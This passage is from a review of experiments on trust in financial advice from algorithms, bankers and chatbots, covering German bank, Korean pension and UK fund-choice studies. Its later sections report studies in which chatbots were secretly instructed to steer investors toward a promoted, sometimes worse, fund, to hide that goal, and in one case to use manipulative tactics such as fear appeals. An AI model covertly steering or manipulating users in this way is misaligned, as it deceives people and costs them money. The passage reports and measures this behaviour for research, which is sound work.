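Filiz and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the students were never offered a human expert. They may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, or disliked handing over a decision to anyone. In the German brokerage trial, 95% of clients turned down free advice from a person. The students also had to accept the robo-adviser's portfolio unchanged, and only 32% of people chose the model for predicting maths scores when they could not change its output. Showing that the students disliked the algorithm in particular would require a group that could delegate to an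 equally good human.

### Wrong beliefs or dislike

People might reject an algorithm because they think it's less competent, or because they dislike using it even when it's just as good. The remedies differ, since evidence of good performance can correct a belief but may not change a dislike. Antoniou separates the two with a model of someone judging an answer from a human or an algorithm. The average bias in favour of the human is

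$$\text{bias} = \frac{\tau_q}{\tau_q+\tau_\eta}(\mu_H-\mu_A) + (c_A-c_H)$$

The first bracket is how much more competent the person believes humans are than algorithms. The second is how much more the person dislikes using an algorithm than a human. The fraction is the weight on prior beliefs. This weight falls as the answer becomes easier to judge (a higher τ<sub>η</sub>).

Suppose someone believes humans are 10 points better on a quality scale, and their dislike of algorithms adds 2 points to their bias. If the answer is hard to judge and prior beliefs get a weight of 0.5, the bias is 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 points. If the answer is easy to judge and the weight falls to 0.1, the bias is 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3 points. A bias therefore comes from beliefs if it disappears when people can check the answer, and from dislike if it stays the same.

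Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. They judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgement. Some participants read that the answers came from economists, some read that the same answers came from AI chatbots, and some saw them with no source. One set of questions had clear mathematical answers, while the other required more judgement.

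People judged the answers about equally favourably under the human and AI labels for both kinds of question. Because the experiment found no bias, it couldn't show whether beliefs or dislike cause one. The two could also have cancelled each other out, for example if people thought chatbots were more competent but disliked relying on them.

The experiment could have missed a modest bias. Antoniou tested whether the two labels produced practically the same results on the mathematical questions, but allowed a difference of up to 1.5 points. The score was the number of answers judged correct minus the number judged incorrect, so changing one judgement moves it by 2. A difference of 1.5 is therefore three-quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points. Marking an economics answer as correct is also very different from leaving a retirement portfolio with an algorithm for years. The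 Vanguard researchers concluded that distaste mattered more than pessimism when clients quit a service combining software with human advisers.

### What a preference for human advice predicts

A preference for people over machines predicts reasonably well which adviser someone will approach, but poorly whose advice they will follow. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports this result for forecasting. The registration of a related study, *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), describes three earlier studies with a similar pattern. People said they preferred advice that combined a human expert with an algorithm, but when they received advice without choosing the source, they updated their forecasts by similar amounts whether it came from a human, an algorithm or both.

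The same reading applies to Gallup's finding that far more Americans have confidence in human advisers than in AI. It may help explain why people hesitate to ask a chatbot about a pension, but it doesn't mean they will discount the answer once they have asked. In Merkle's experiments, people gave ChatGPT's answers more credit than the professional's.

For a company offering AI advice, people's preferences therefore matter most when they decide whether to use it. Showing people a sample recommendation before they choose might attract more of them than telling them how accurate the system is. Merkle's explanation suggests this, though the experiments didn't test it.

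### More reliance is useful only if the advice is good

In the forecasting experiments, following the algorithm more closely usually made people more accurate because the researchers had chosen good advice. Financial advice from a chatbot is not guaranteed to be good. If the weight someone gives to advice rises from 0.30 to 0.45, as it did with the algorithm label in the photograph experiment, both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice grow by half.

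King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* compares the portfolios that 190 professional advisers and nine AI models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, chose for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose more cautious portfolios than the professionals did, but this reduced long-term volatility only a little. The researchers estimate that this caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested.

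For an investor who would otherwise have held the professionals' portfolio and faces that maximum loss, moving 30% of the money into the AI's portfolio and leaving it there would cost £12,600, and moving 45% would cost £18,900. An investor who would otherwise have left everything in cash might gain from the same recommendation, and would then gain more by following it fully.

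## AI investment advice with and without a banker at a German savings bank

The Ontario experiment found only weak signs that people prefer advice from a person using an AI tool. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, tested this kind of advice on customers visiting their own bank and found a clearer effect. Cathy Yang, Kevin Bauer, Xitong Li and Oliver Hinz ran the experiment in autumn 2021 with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In the experiment, investors earned interest if the borrower repaid and lost their whole stake if the borrower defaulted.

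### How the researchers produced the advice

The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform. It estimated the chance of default from seven details, including the borrower's income and occupation and the loan's interest rate. Its predictions were right for 73% of new loans, but if 73% of borrowers repay, predicting repayment for everyone would be just as accurate. A more informative measure is how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it would rate the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

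Twenty-seven bankers from two branches then assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the model's risk rating. They earned €10 for a correct recommendation on each of two randomly chosen decisions. Their recommendations matched the model's about 59% of the time before they saw its rating and 70% afterwards.

The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's own, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The p-value implies a range from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the bankers didn't improve the advice much, if at all, and may have made it slightly worse.

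### What the customers did

Research assistants recruited 137 customers in the two branches. The researchers dropped seven who gave the same answer for every loan, leaving 130 for the analysis. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They made each decision twice, first on their own and then after reading a risk rating and a recommendation on a screen.

The researchers randomly split customers into three groups and told them that the advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups got the same advice, the bankers' most common final answer for each loan, but the third group was not told about the AI.

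On six of the ten loans, the AI's risk rating, recommendation or both differed from the bankers'. The fairest comparison uses the other four, where all customers received the same advice.

| Source named | Decisions matching the advice beforehand | Decisions matching it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

On these loans, customers who got the AI's advice alone did not, on average, move towards it or away from it, although some may have moved each way. When a banker was involved, customers' initial disagreement with the advice shrank by about 40%.

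In a regression on all ten loans that adjusts for age, attitude to risk and initial decisions, the estimated effect of the banker's involvement is 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 6 to 25. The estimate for the four loans alone is 13.6 points. The larger sample adds little independent support, because nearly all its information about the banker's involvement comes from the same four loans. Where the advice differed, the regression can't separate the effect of naming a banker from the effect of the different advice, because it has a separate term for each combination of loan and advice.

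The effect was 21 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate and 9 points for the rest, though the 9-point effect could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a banker's involvement matters most when people are uncertain. But a rough calculation that treats the two groups of loans as separate samples gives the 12-point difference a range of about −5 to 29. Each estimate also depends mainly on two of the four loans. The advice was to decline both of the riskier loans and invest in both of the safer ones, so the difference may simply reflect customers taking a warning more seriously when it comes from a banker.

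### Reassurance or a belief in better advice

Customers who read only about a banker followed the same advice about 5 percentage points more often than those who also read about the AI, with a range of about −2 to 13. This counts against the explanation that customers followed the banker with AI because they thought two advisers would catch each other's mistakes, since removing the AI should then have made the advice less persuasive.

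That leaves the possibility that customers thought bankers were more accurate than AI. The researchers tested this in an online experiment in summer 2024 with 100 German speakers, 87 of whom they included in the analysis. All participants decided on the same ten loans and got identical advice. Before learning who their adviser was, they expected a banker to be right 65% of the time on average, an AI 69% and a banker with an AI 76%. The researchers then told everyone that their adviser was right about 70% of the time.

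After adjusting for their earlier expectations, participants still followed the banker with AI 7.1 points more often than the AI alone, close to the 6.6 points without the adjustment. They also expected a banker working alone to be slightly less accurate than the AI, so a belief in bankers' skill is unlikely to explain how the bank's customers responded to the banker-only label. However, the online participants were younger than the bank's customers and may have had a lower opinion of bankers.

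The online effect was about half the size of the one in the branches, but this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Differences in the descriptions may also have contributed. In the branches, both texts that mentioned a banker included a promise that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead the customer. The AI text and all the online texts lacked this promise. Customers used to advisers who earn commission had good reason to care about that promise.

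Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser. They estimate that the banker's involvement, through this trust, raised agreement with the advice by 4.0 points (range 0.5 to 7.6) among online participants who were unsure of their first decisions. They found no such effect among confident participants.

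The evidence that emotional trust explains the effect is weaker than the evidence that beliefs about accuracy do not. The researchers tested five possible explanations, which raises the odds that one would look significant by chance. Participants rated their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already followed the advice. On average, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust and trust in the adviser's expertise by about the same amount, and neither increase was statistically significant. Adjusting for emotional trust reduced the 7.1-point effect only to 5.9 points, which leaves most of it unexplained.

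### Did the customers gain?

The business school HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, says in a press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), that customers who got advice from a banker with AI "achieved better financial returns". The published estimate is a 44.92% higher payoff than with AI alone. That figure comes from a regression on log(payoff + 1). The researchers added 1 because a default leaves a payoff of zero, which has no logarithm.

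The transformation greatly exaggerates the gain. Suppose the banker's involvement keeps 8 customers in 100 out of a loan that defaults, so each of them has €100 instead of nothing. The average payoff rises by €8, while the average of the transformed payoff rises by

$$0.08 \times [\log(101) - \log(1)] \approx 0.37$$

which converts to an increase of about 45%. If the researchers had recorded the same payoffs in cents, log(101) would become log(10,001), and the same calculation would give about 110%. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that this problem affects all transformations of this kind, and concludes that nobody should read their results as percentages. A gain of about €8 per €100 is a more sensible reading of the bank's result.

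Even this gain comes from the four loans with identical advice, and that advice was right every time. Across the ten loans, the AI and the bankers were each right on seven. Both mistakenly recommended a loan that defaulted and advised against one that would have turned €100 into €231. The published loan terms and outcomes are enough to calculate what a customer would have earned by following every recommendation.

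| Decisions | Average payoff per €100 |
|---|---|
| Customers' own first decisions | €115 |
| Investing in all ten loans | €112 |
| Following all the banker-with-AI advice | €111 |
| Customers' decisions after advice, all groups | €111 |
| Following all the AI's advice | €107 |
| Keeping the money every time | €100 |

Customers earned about €4 less per loan after receiving advice than they would have from their first decisions, though their payoffs also varied less. Ten loans are too few to show either that the advice was bad or that following it more closely makes customers better off, since one more default among the high-interest loans could have reversed this result.

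The banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive but not more accurate. Each customer whom the advice persuaded to invest in the recommended loan that defaulted lost €100. If more of the recommendations had been wrong, the same trust would have cost customers money overall, and Yang and colleagues warn about misplaced trust. This is a concern for rules such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. A human reviewer who catches few errors may still make customers more willing to act on the ones that remain.

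### How far the result applies

The stakes were low. Customers were investing the researchers' money, and they knew that at least 10% of them would be paid for one of their 20 decisions, so any single decision had about a 1 in 200 chance of being paid. The loans had already ended, so nobody had to open an account or wait up to five years for the result. The payoffs were also generous. The borrower whose loan turned €100 into €231 would have repaid about €153 in monthly instalments. An investor could have reached €231 only by reinvesting each instalment at a similar rate.

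The study took place in two neighbouring branches, and the average session lasted 17 minutes. It can't show whether customers would keep trusting a banker's advice after one of their loans defaulted. No group received advice that bankers had produced without AI.

Other experiments have produced different results on what a human adds. In *"In Design and Humans we Trust"?*, Breuer, Breuer and Renerken report two German experiments with 219 people, mostly students or recent graduates. Some received portfolio advice directly from software, while others heard the same advice from a bank employee on a video call. Those who spoke to the employee trusted their adviser 0.43 points more on a five-point scale but followed the advice less. The second result is weak because it was significant only at the 10% level and only after adjusting for personality and cultural attitudes. Still, it is a reason to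 doubt that people always follow advice more when they trust the adviser more.

Mentioning AI can make a doctor's advice less persuasive. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was attributed to a doctor with AI rather than a doctor alone. Results vary across such studies, according to the review in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. In the bank experiment, customers followed the banker-only advice slightly more often, which is compatible with a small effect of this kind.

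Evidence from real accounts supports the idea that human contact can matter even when it doesn't improve the investments. Some of Vanguard's advisers kept more clients than others did, without affecting returns. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, found that these advisers met their clients more often in ordinary times, while the rest became more active only after losses, which may explain the difference. When the other advisers' clients left, they were more likely to say that they disagreed with the service's methods or wanted to manage their own money.

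The savings-bank result is weak evidence of how people respond to chatbots. The AI in the experiment gave a risk rating and a yes-or-no recommendation, and customers couldn't ask it anything. A chatbot can explain its reasoning, answer follow-up questions and reassure a nervous user, so it may provide some of the comfort that customers got from knowing a banker was involved.

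## How far an AI recommendation moves a pension portfolio

The savings-bank customers could only accept or reject the advice on each loan. Someone dividing a pension among funds can follow advice partly, for example by moving some money into shares but less than the adviser suggested. Choi and colleagues measured how far people follow such advice. Their paper is from August 2026, but they ran the experiment in spring 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were among OpenAI's best models.

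### Two portfolios from the same information

The 400 participants were South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. They then saw a portfolio from "an AI system" beside their own and could change their allocation.

The researchers gave both models the same table and the same prompt, which asked for high returns with less volatility. GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money in high-risk products, while GPT-4o put 20% there. Each participant saw one of these portfolios, chosen at random, and half of each group also read a short rationale for it.

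The models' answers also varied from one run to the next. The researchers ran the prompt 100 times on each model and used the most common portfolio, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. So a saver who asked GPT-4o once would usually have got a different portfolio from the one used in the experiment.

The prompt gave only the whole sample's age range, so neither portfolio was tailored to the person reading it. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 30% in Product 11 and 20% in Product 8, although Product 8 had the higher three-year return and the lower volatility. By the researchers' own method, swapping those two weights would have raised the portfolio's expected return from 6.0% to 6.2% a year and cut its volatility from 9.6% to 8.8%.

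### How pass-through works

Pass-through is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that shows up in people's final choices. Suppose one group receives advice to hold 30% in shares and another receives advice to hold 70%. If the first group ends up with an average of 45% and the second with 60%, then

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{difference between the groups' final averages}}{\text{difference between the recommendations}} = \frac{60-45}{70-30} = \frac{15}{40} = 37.5\%$$

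Weight on advice compares each person's final choice with their first one. Some people would change their portfolio just because they got a second look at it, and weight on advice counts those changes if they move towards the recommendation. Pass-through avoids this problem because both groups got a second look and only the recommendation differed.

With eleven products, the researchers first had to reduce each portfolio to a single number. They placed it on the line between the two recommendations:

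$$a(p) = \frac{(r^A - r^C)\cdot(p - r^C)}{\lVert r^A - r^C\rVert^2}$$

Here *p* is the list of eleven weights in someone's portfolio, and *r*<sup>A</sup> and *r*<sup>C</sup> are the aggressive and conservative recommendations. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The conservative recommendation scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1, so the difference between the two groups' average scores is the pass-through.

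This score gives the most weight to the products on which the recommendations differ most. GPT-4o put 5% in Product 8 and 5% in Product 11, while GPT-4 Turbo put in 20% and 30%, and these two gaps account for 63% of the weight in the formula. The score therefore mostly reflects how much people put into these two risky products.

After adjusting for people's initial portfolios, Choi and colleagues estimate a pass-through of 37%, with a 95% range of 30% to 43%. The same calculation on the Ontario experiment's share allocations gives 20% to 31%, depending on investor type. That comparison is rough because the Ontario groups given sound and unsound advice took part three months apart.

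### More risk, but no clear change in efficiency

The next table breaks down the result. The effect is the average difference between people who saw the aggressive portfolio and those who saw the conservative one.

| Measure | Aggressive advice | Conservative advice | Effect on final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6.0% | 2.9% | +1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 9.6% | 3.3% | +2.1 points | 34% |
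| Share in high-risk products | 60% | 20% | +13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | 20% | 40% | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products | 7 | 10 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.54 | 0.61 | +0.01 (not significant) | None detectable |

These effects would matter in a real pension. A balance that grows at 5.2% a year for 15 years ends up about 19% larger than one that grows at 4%. But the extra return compensates for risk, and "expected return" here means only the product's return over the past three years. Two similar savers could end up with noticeably different pensions because they happened to ask different models.

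The Sharpe ratio result is much less informative. The two recommendations had similar ratios, so even if everyone had copied the advice exactly, the groups would have differed by only 0.07. The ratios also depend on the assumption that the products' returns are uncorrelated. That was true in the simulation that set participants' bonuses, but real funds that hold shares tend to fall together. If every pair of products has a correlation of 0.2, the ranking reverses, with a ratio of about 0.45 for the aggressive portfolio and 0.39 for the conservative one.

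The experiment also can't show whether either recommendation was better than no advice, because everyone received one. Sharpe ratios rose by an average of 0.08 among people whose first portfolios were below the median on that measure, and fell by an average of 0.04 among the rest. The advice may have caused the improvement, but unusually poor first attempts tend to improve on a second try anyway. Choi and colleagues also decline to treat the pattern as a gain from advice.

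### Most people went about halfway

Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their portfolio after seeing the recommendation. Among those who did, 95% moved towards the advice, and on average they covered about half the distance. The average weight on advice was 0.41 when the people who changed nothing are included.

The 95% figure overstates how closely people followed the advice. Both recommendations spread money over many products, so a move towards one was often also a move towards the other. About half of the average revision, measured by squared distance, also went in directions that the advice hadn't suggested. A better test compares people's changes with both the recommended portfolio they saw and the one they didn't. The changes closely tracked the portfolio they saw and didn't track the other at all, so people were responding to the particular advice they received.

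Older studies also found that people only partly adopt advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. For *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv asked 30 students to date historical events such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's estimate and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, when about 0.44 would have been best. The half who knew more history gave it a weight of 0.20, and the other half 0.33.

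Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. The Korean participants moved further toward the advice than the students, perhaps because choosing among eleven pension products is harder than guessing a date, or because the recommended percentages were on the screen, ready to copy.

Moving halfway toward the advice was clearly too little for some of the history questions, which had right answers. It's harder to call it a mistake in the pension task, because participants knew their own age, debts and tolerance for losses, and the models had none of this information. A 54-year-old with a large mortgage, for example, had good reason not to copy GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio.

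People may not adjust well for relevant information that an algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people combining their own forecast with an algorithm's use much the same weights whether or not they have such information. A saver who always moves halfway towards the recommended portfolio would move too little when the advice suits them and too much when it doesn't account for their mortgage.

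### Did the rationale help?

If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, giving the reasons should make them follow it more. In the experiment, pass-through was 41% with a rationale and 32% without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The p-value implies that the effect of a rationale could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 22, which would increase pass-through by two-thirds.

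The rationales were also weak. Each was a short paragraph that was identical for everyone who saw it and didn't refer to the reader's circumstances. GPT-4 Turbo's paragraph described its portfolio as "balanced", although it put 30% in one of the two riskiest products. A rationale that explained why a particular saver should change a particular holding might have a larger effect.

A more persuasive explanation may not help people recognise bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment outside finance on appropriate reliance, which means following an AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by only 2 to 4 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40% of the time without an explanation and 38% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

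### People who thought their own portfolio was better

After the task, participants compared their first portfolio with the recommendation. Twenty-seven percent believed theirs had both a higher expected return and lower risk, but only 3% were right by the researchers' calculations. Those who wrongly believed it closed about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios by about as much as other people did, but less of the change was toward the recommendation.

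Overconfidence may have made them ignore the advice, but the researchers asked the question after people had made their final choice. Someone who had rejected the advice for another reason could therefore have justified it afterwards by rating their own portfolio more highly. Other differences between the two groups may also matter, since the estimated gap shrank by about a quarter after the researchers adjusted for participants' understanding of the task, attitudes to AI and similar characteristics.

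The 27% figure is a doubtful measure of overconfidence. The question had four answers, so if everyone had guessed, about 25% would have picked this one. Pure guessing wouldn't explain why these people followed the advice less, so some of them probably believed their answer. To test whether that belief affects how far people follow the advice, researchers could show a random half of participants an accurate comparison of the two portfolios before they make their final choice.

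### From the experiment to a real pension

OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models, and a current model given the same table might make different recommendations. The pass-through estimate may be less affected, because participants saw only a column of percentages, plus a short rationale in half the cases, and didn't know which model had produced the advice. But people have used chatbots a great deal since spring 2024 and may now trust them more or less than they did then.

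Participants also couldn't ask the AI anything, whereas a real user can object, mention a mortgage or ask for a safer portfolio. The next section covers chatbots that use conversation to steer people, but conversation doesn't always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or a human adviser, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were similar in all three groups.

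The stakes were small compared with a pension. A computer simulated each portfolio's growth until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20). This gave participants a reason to consider both risk and return. But people may take risks with a $20 bonus that they would refuse to take with their retirement savings, and participants received at least 500 won however badly their portfolios did.

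Participants also didn't have to carry out their choice or live with the results. The session took about 20 minutes, and changing the portfolio meant typing new percentages into the same table. With a real pension, some of the 81% who revised would never have logged in to make the change, and others might have reversed it after a bad year. The 37% figure is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what happens in real accounts.

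Data from real accounts are starting to appear. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked American investors' conversations with an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini to their later trades and holdings. Adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by an estimated 7.6 percentage points, and the investors with the least diversified portfolios gained the most. These investors chose whether and when to start using the assistant, so some may have been planning to diversify already. The Korean experiment used random assignment, which rules out that explanation, but it includes no trades.

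## Chatbots told to steer investors

The Korean savers saw a column of percentages from an AI with no financial stake in their choice. A chatbot can also argue for its recommendation, and a company can instruct it to favour the products that earn the company more. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how much a chatbot with such instructions changes people's investment choices. In a third paper from that year, a chatbot was given similar instructions to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about investing.

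### A choice between two funds with a right answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) recruited 2,300 people to act as investors in an online experiment in April and May 2026. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p, and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index. Provider A charged 2 units on every contribution and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

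Neither provider was cheaper on both fees, but once an investor had fixed their contribution, one of the funds was dominated. The final value was

$$(\text{contribution} - \text{fixed fee}) \times (1 - \text{percentage fee}) \times \text{index growth}$$

and index growth was the same for both funds. With a contribution of 50 units, the first two terms come to 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 for A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 for B. With 100 units, they come to 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. Provider A was therefore better for contributions up to 66 units and B was better from 67, whatever the index did.

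The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the researchers randomly instructed it to favour A or B. The prompt included the investor's contribution and both sets of fees, but no arguments for either provider. The researchers told the chatbot to "subtly steer" anyone who asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to reveal that it was committed to one provider. Each investor had to send between one and ten messages.

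The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the dominated fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally described chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot described as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

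Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of people who chose correctly by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Assuming the advice made nobody switch to the other fund, the chatbot corrected about 65% of the people who would have chosen badly and misled about 46% of those who would have chosen well, so the larger drop doesn't mean that people were easier to mislead than to help.

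The last column shows the pass-through, which at 53% is higher than the 37% in the Korean pension experiment, perhaps because the chatbot could answer questions. But the Korean savers could move partway towards the advice and had their own reasons for preferring one portfolio, while these investors faced an arithmetic puzzle with two possible answers.

The pass-through figures are the most reliable, because the researchers randomised which fund each adviser promoted. Comparisons between advisers are less reliable, because the treatments ran on different days and the groups differed. For example, 54% of investors with lay advisers came from Europe, compared with 37% of those without advice. Adjusting for such differences changed the main estimates by less than 3 points.

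Choosing the dominated fund also cost very little. An investor who contributed all 100 units could expect about £2.54 from the better fund and lost about 6p on average by choosing the other. The average loss was never more than about 9p, so investors had little reason to spend time checking the advice, although it was hard to tell from fees of 3% and 9% that the difference was so small. They might have checked more carefully with their own savings.

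Many investors seem to have relied on a rule of thumb. Without advice, 88% of those who should have chosen B did so, but 72% of those who should have chosen A also chose B. B's lower percentage fee probably attracted them, since it resembles the annual charge that index investors learn to keep down. When the chatbot promoted A to people who should have chosen B, only 48% chose correctly. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that even investors who choose well on their own are vulnerable, and doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. But many of these people probably had the right answer without working it out, so the result is weaker evidence about investors who can do the calculation.

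### Disclosing the bank's interest

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew the bank's bonus depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical, but pass-through was 2 points higher than with the neutral chatbot. The reported standard errors imply a range from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 11, which rules out a large protective effect of this disclosure.

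However, the disclosure was vague. Investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased. The bank version also introduced a bank and a bonus at the same time. Some investors may have trusted a bank's chatbot more than an anonymous one, which could have offset any suspicion about the bonus.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment that tested a more specific disclosure. In it, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22% chose a sponsored title. The share was 61% among people who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 56% when the researchers also warned people in advance and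 labelled each promoted book "Sponsored". The fall of nearly 6 points could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

Disclosure can have some effect, though. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 in which a chatbot arguing for an assigned position was less persuasive when its intent to persuade was disclosed. People may resist more when they learn that a chatbot is trying to change their minds than when they learn that someone could earn a bonus. The experiment didn't involve financial products, so this kind of disclosure still needs testing on a choice between funds.

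### Why the chatbot beat paid human advisers

The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, and investors knew the advisers could earn a bonus. Lay advisers had clearly less influence than the bank's chatbot. The evidence on professional advisers is weaker because only 200 investors spoke to one. The professionals' pass-through was 10 points lower than that of the two chatbot groups combined, but a rough calculation gives a range from about 3 points higher to 23 points lower.

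Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to a human adviser, most commonly just one, so the number of messages doesn't explain the chatbot's greater success. The chatbot tended to write longer answers than the human advisers and discussed the providers' fees more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81%). The two made clear recommendations at similar rates. Across all conversations, a clear recommendation was associated with a success rate about 35 percentage points higher, and arguments about risk with a lower one. Risk was irrelevant here because both funds tracked the same index.

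These differences explain almost none of the chatbot's advantage. Greubel and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each transcript from 1 to 9. They didn't tell it whether the adviser was human, and told it to ignore the investor's reactions to the advice. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for this score reduced the gap in success rates from 12 percentage points to 2, though the gap was 6 points when the researchers also adjusted for measures of language such as tone.

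The score is a weak explanation because it doesn't show what made the messages persuasive. GPT-5 mini was also grading its own writing, although Claude Haiku 4.5 produced similar results. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so some may have trusted an AI more with arithmetic. Giving people identical messages labeled as human or AI would test this.

Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it gave bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one.

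### A stable fund or a risky one

Most investment decisions have no answer that is right for everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's study of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, included one such decision. In the finance task, 3,309 people in the US, UK and India divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the American and British versions, the stable fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more.

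After making a first allocation, participants either talked to the chatbot for at least five turns or read six cards with arguments favouring one fund. Comparing the groups shows what the chatbot added to one-sided written information. Some participants got a chatbot with a hidden goal of promoting one fund and instructions not to deceive them. For others, the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The percentages below come from the published counts.

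| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the majority of the money to the promoted fund, having started with most in the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved at least half of the remaining money to the promoted fund, having already favoured it or split evenly | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Invested some of a real bonus in the final portfolio | 52% | 60% | 62% |
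| Asked to discuss the portfolio with a professional adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

The first two outcomes were changes in how participants allocated imaginary money, though Akbulut and colleagues describe them as changes in belief. The researchers had asked participants to choose the split that would earn the most over five years, so the allocations partly reflect what participants believed about the funds, but they don't show whether participants remained convinced afterwards.

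The last two outcomes are closer to action, and the chatbot affected them much less. The share of people investing their bonus rose by 8 to 10 points, which is statistically significant, while requests for an adviser rose by 2 or 3 points, which could be due to chance. The bonus was at most $1 or £1, and participants learned only at the end that the market simulation meant to decide its value never took place.

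Investing the bonus also doesn't show that the chatbot had misled someone. People could invest it in whatever portfolio they had chosen, including one that went against the advice. The bonus would double if the portfolio gained more than 5% and halve only if it lost more than 5%. Someone who held only the stable fund would have doubled the bonus in a typical good year and lost none of it in a typical bad one, so investing it was a sensible bet.

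Explicitly instructing the chatbot to manipulate people had little additional effect. It made a statistically significant difference only among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund or had split their money evenly. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in separate conversations about public policy, where the chatbot used them in 30% of its responses with the instruction and 9% without it. In finance, a hidden goal seems to have been enough to change people's allocations, even without the instruction to manipulate.

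Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Indian participants chose between different funds than participants elsewhere, so this may not reflect a difference in how easily people are persuaded.

### Using persuasion to correct mistakes

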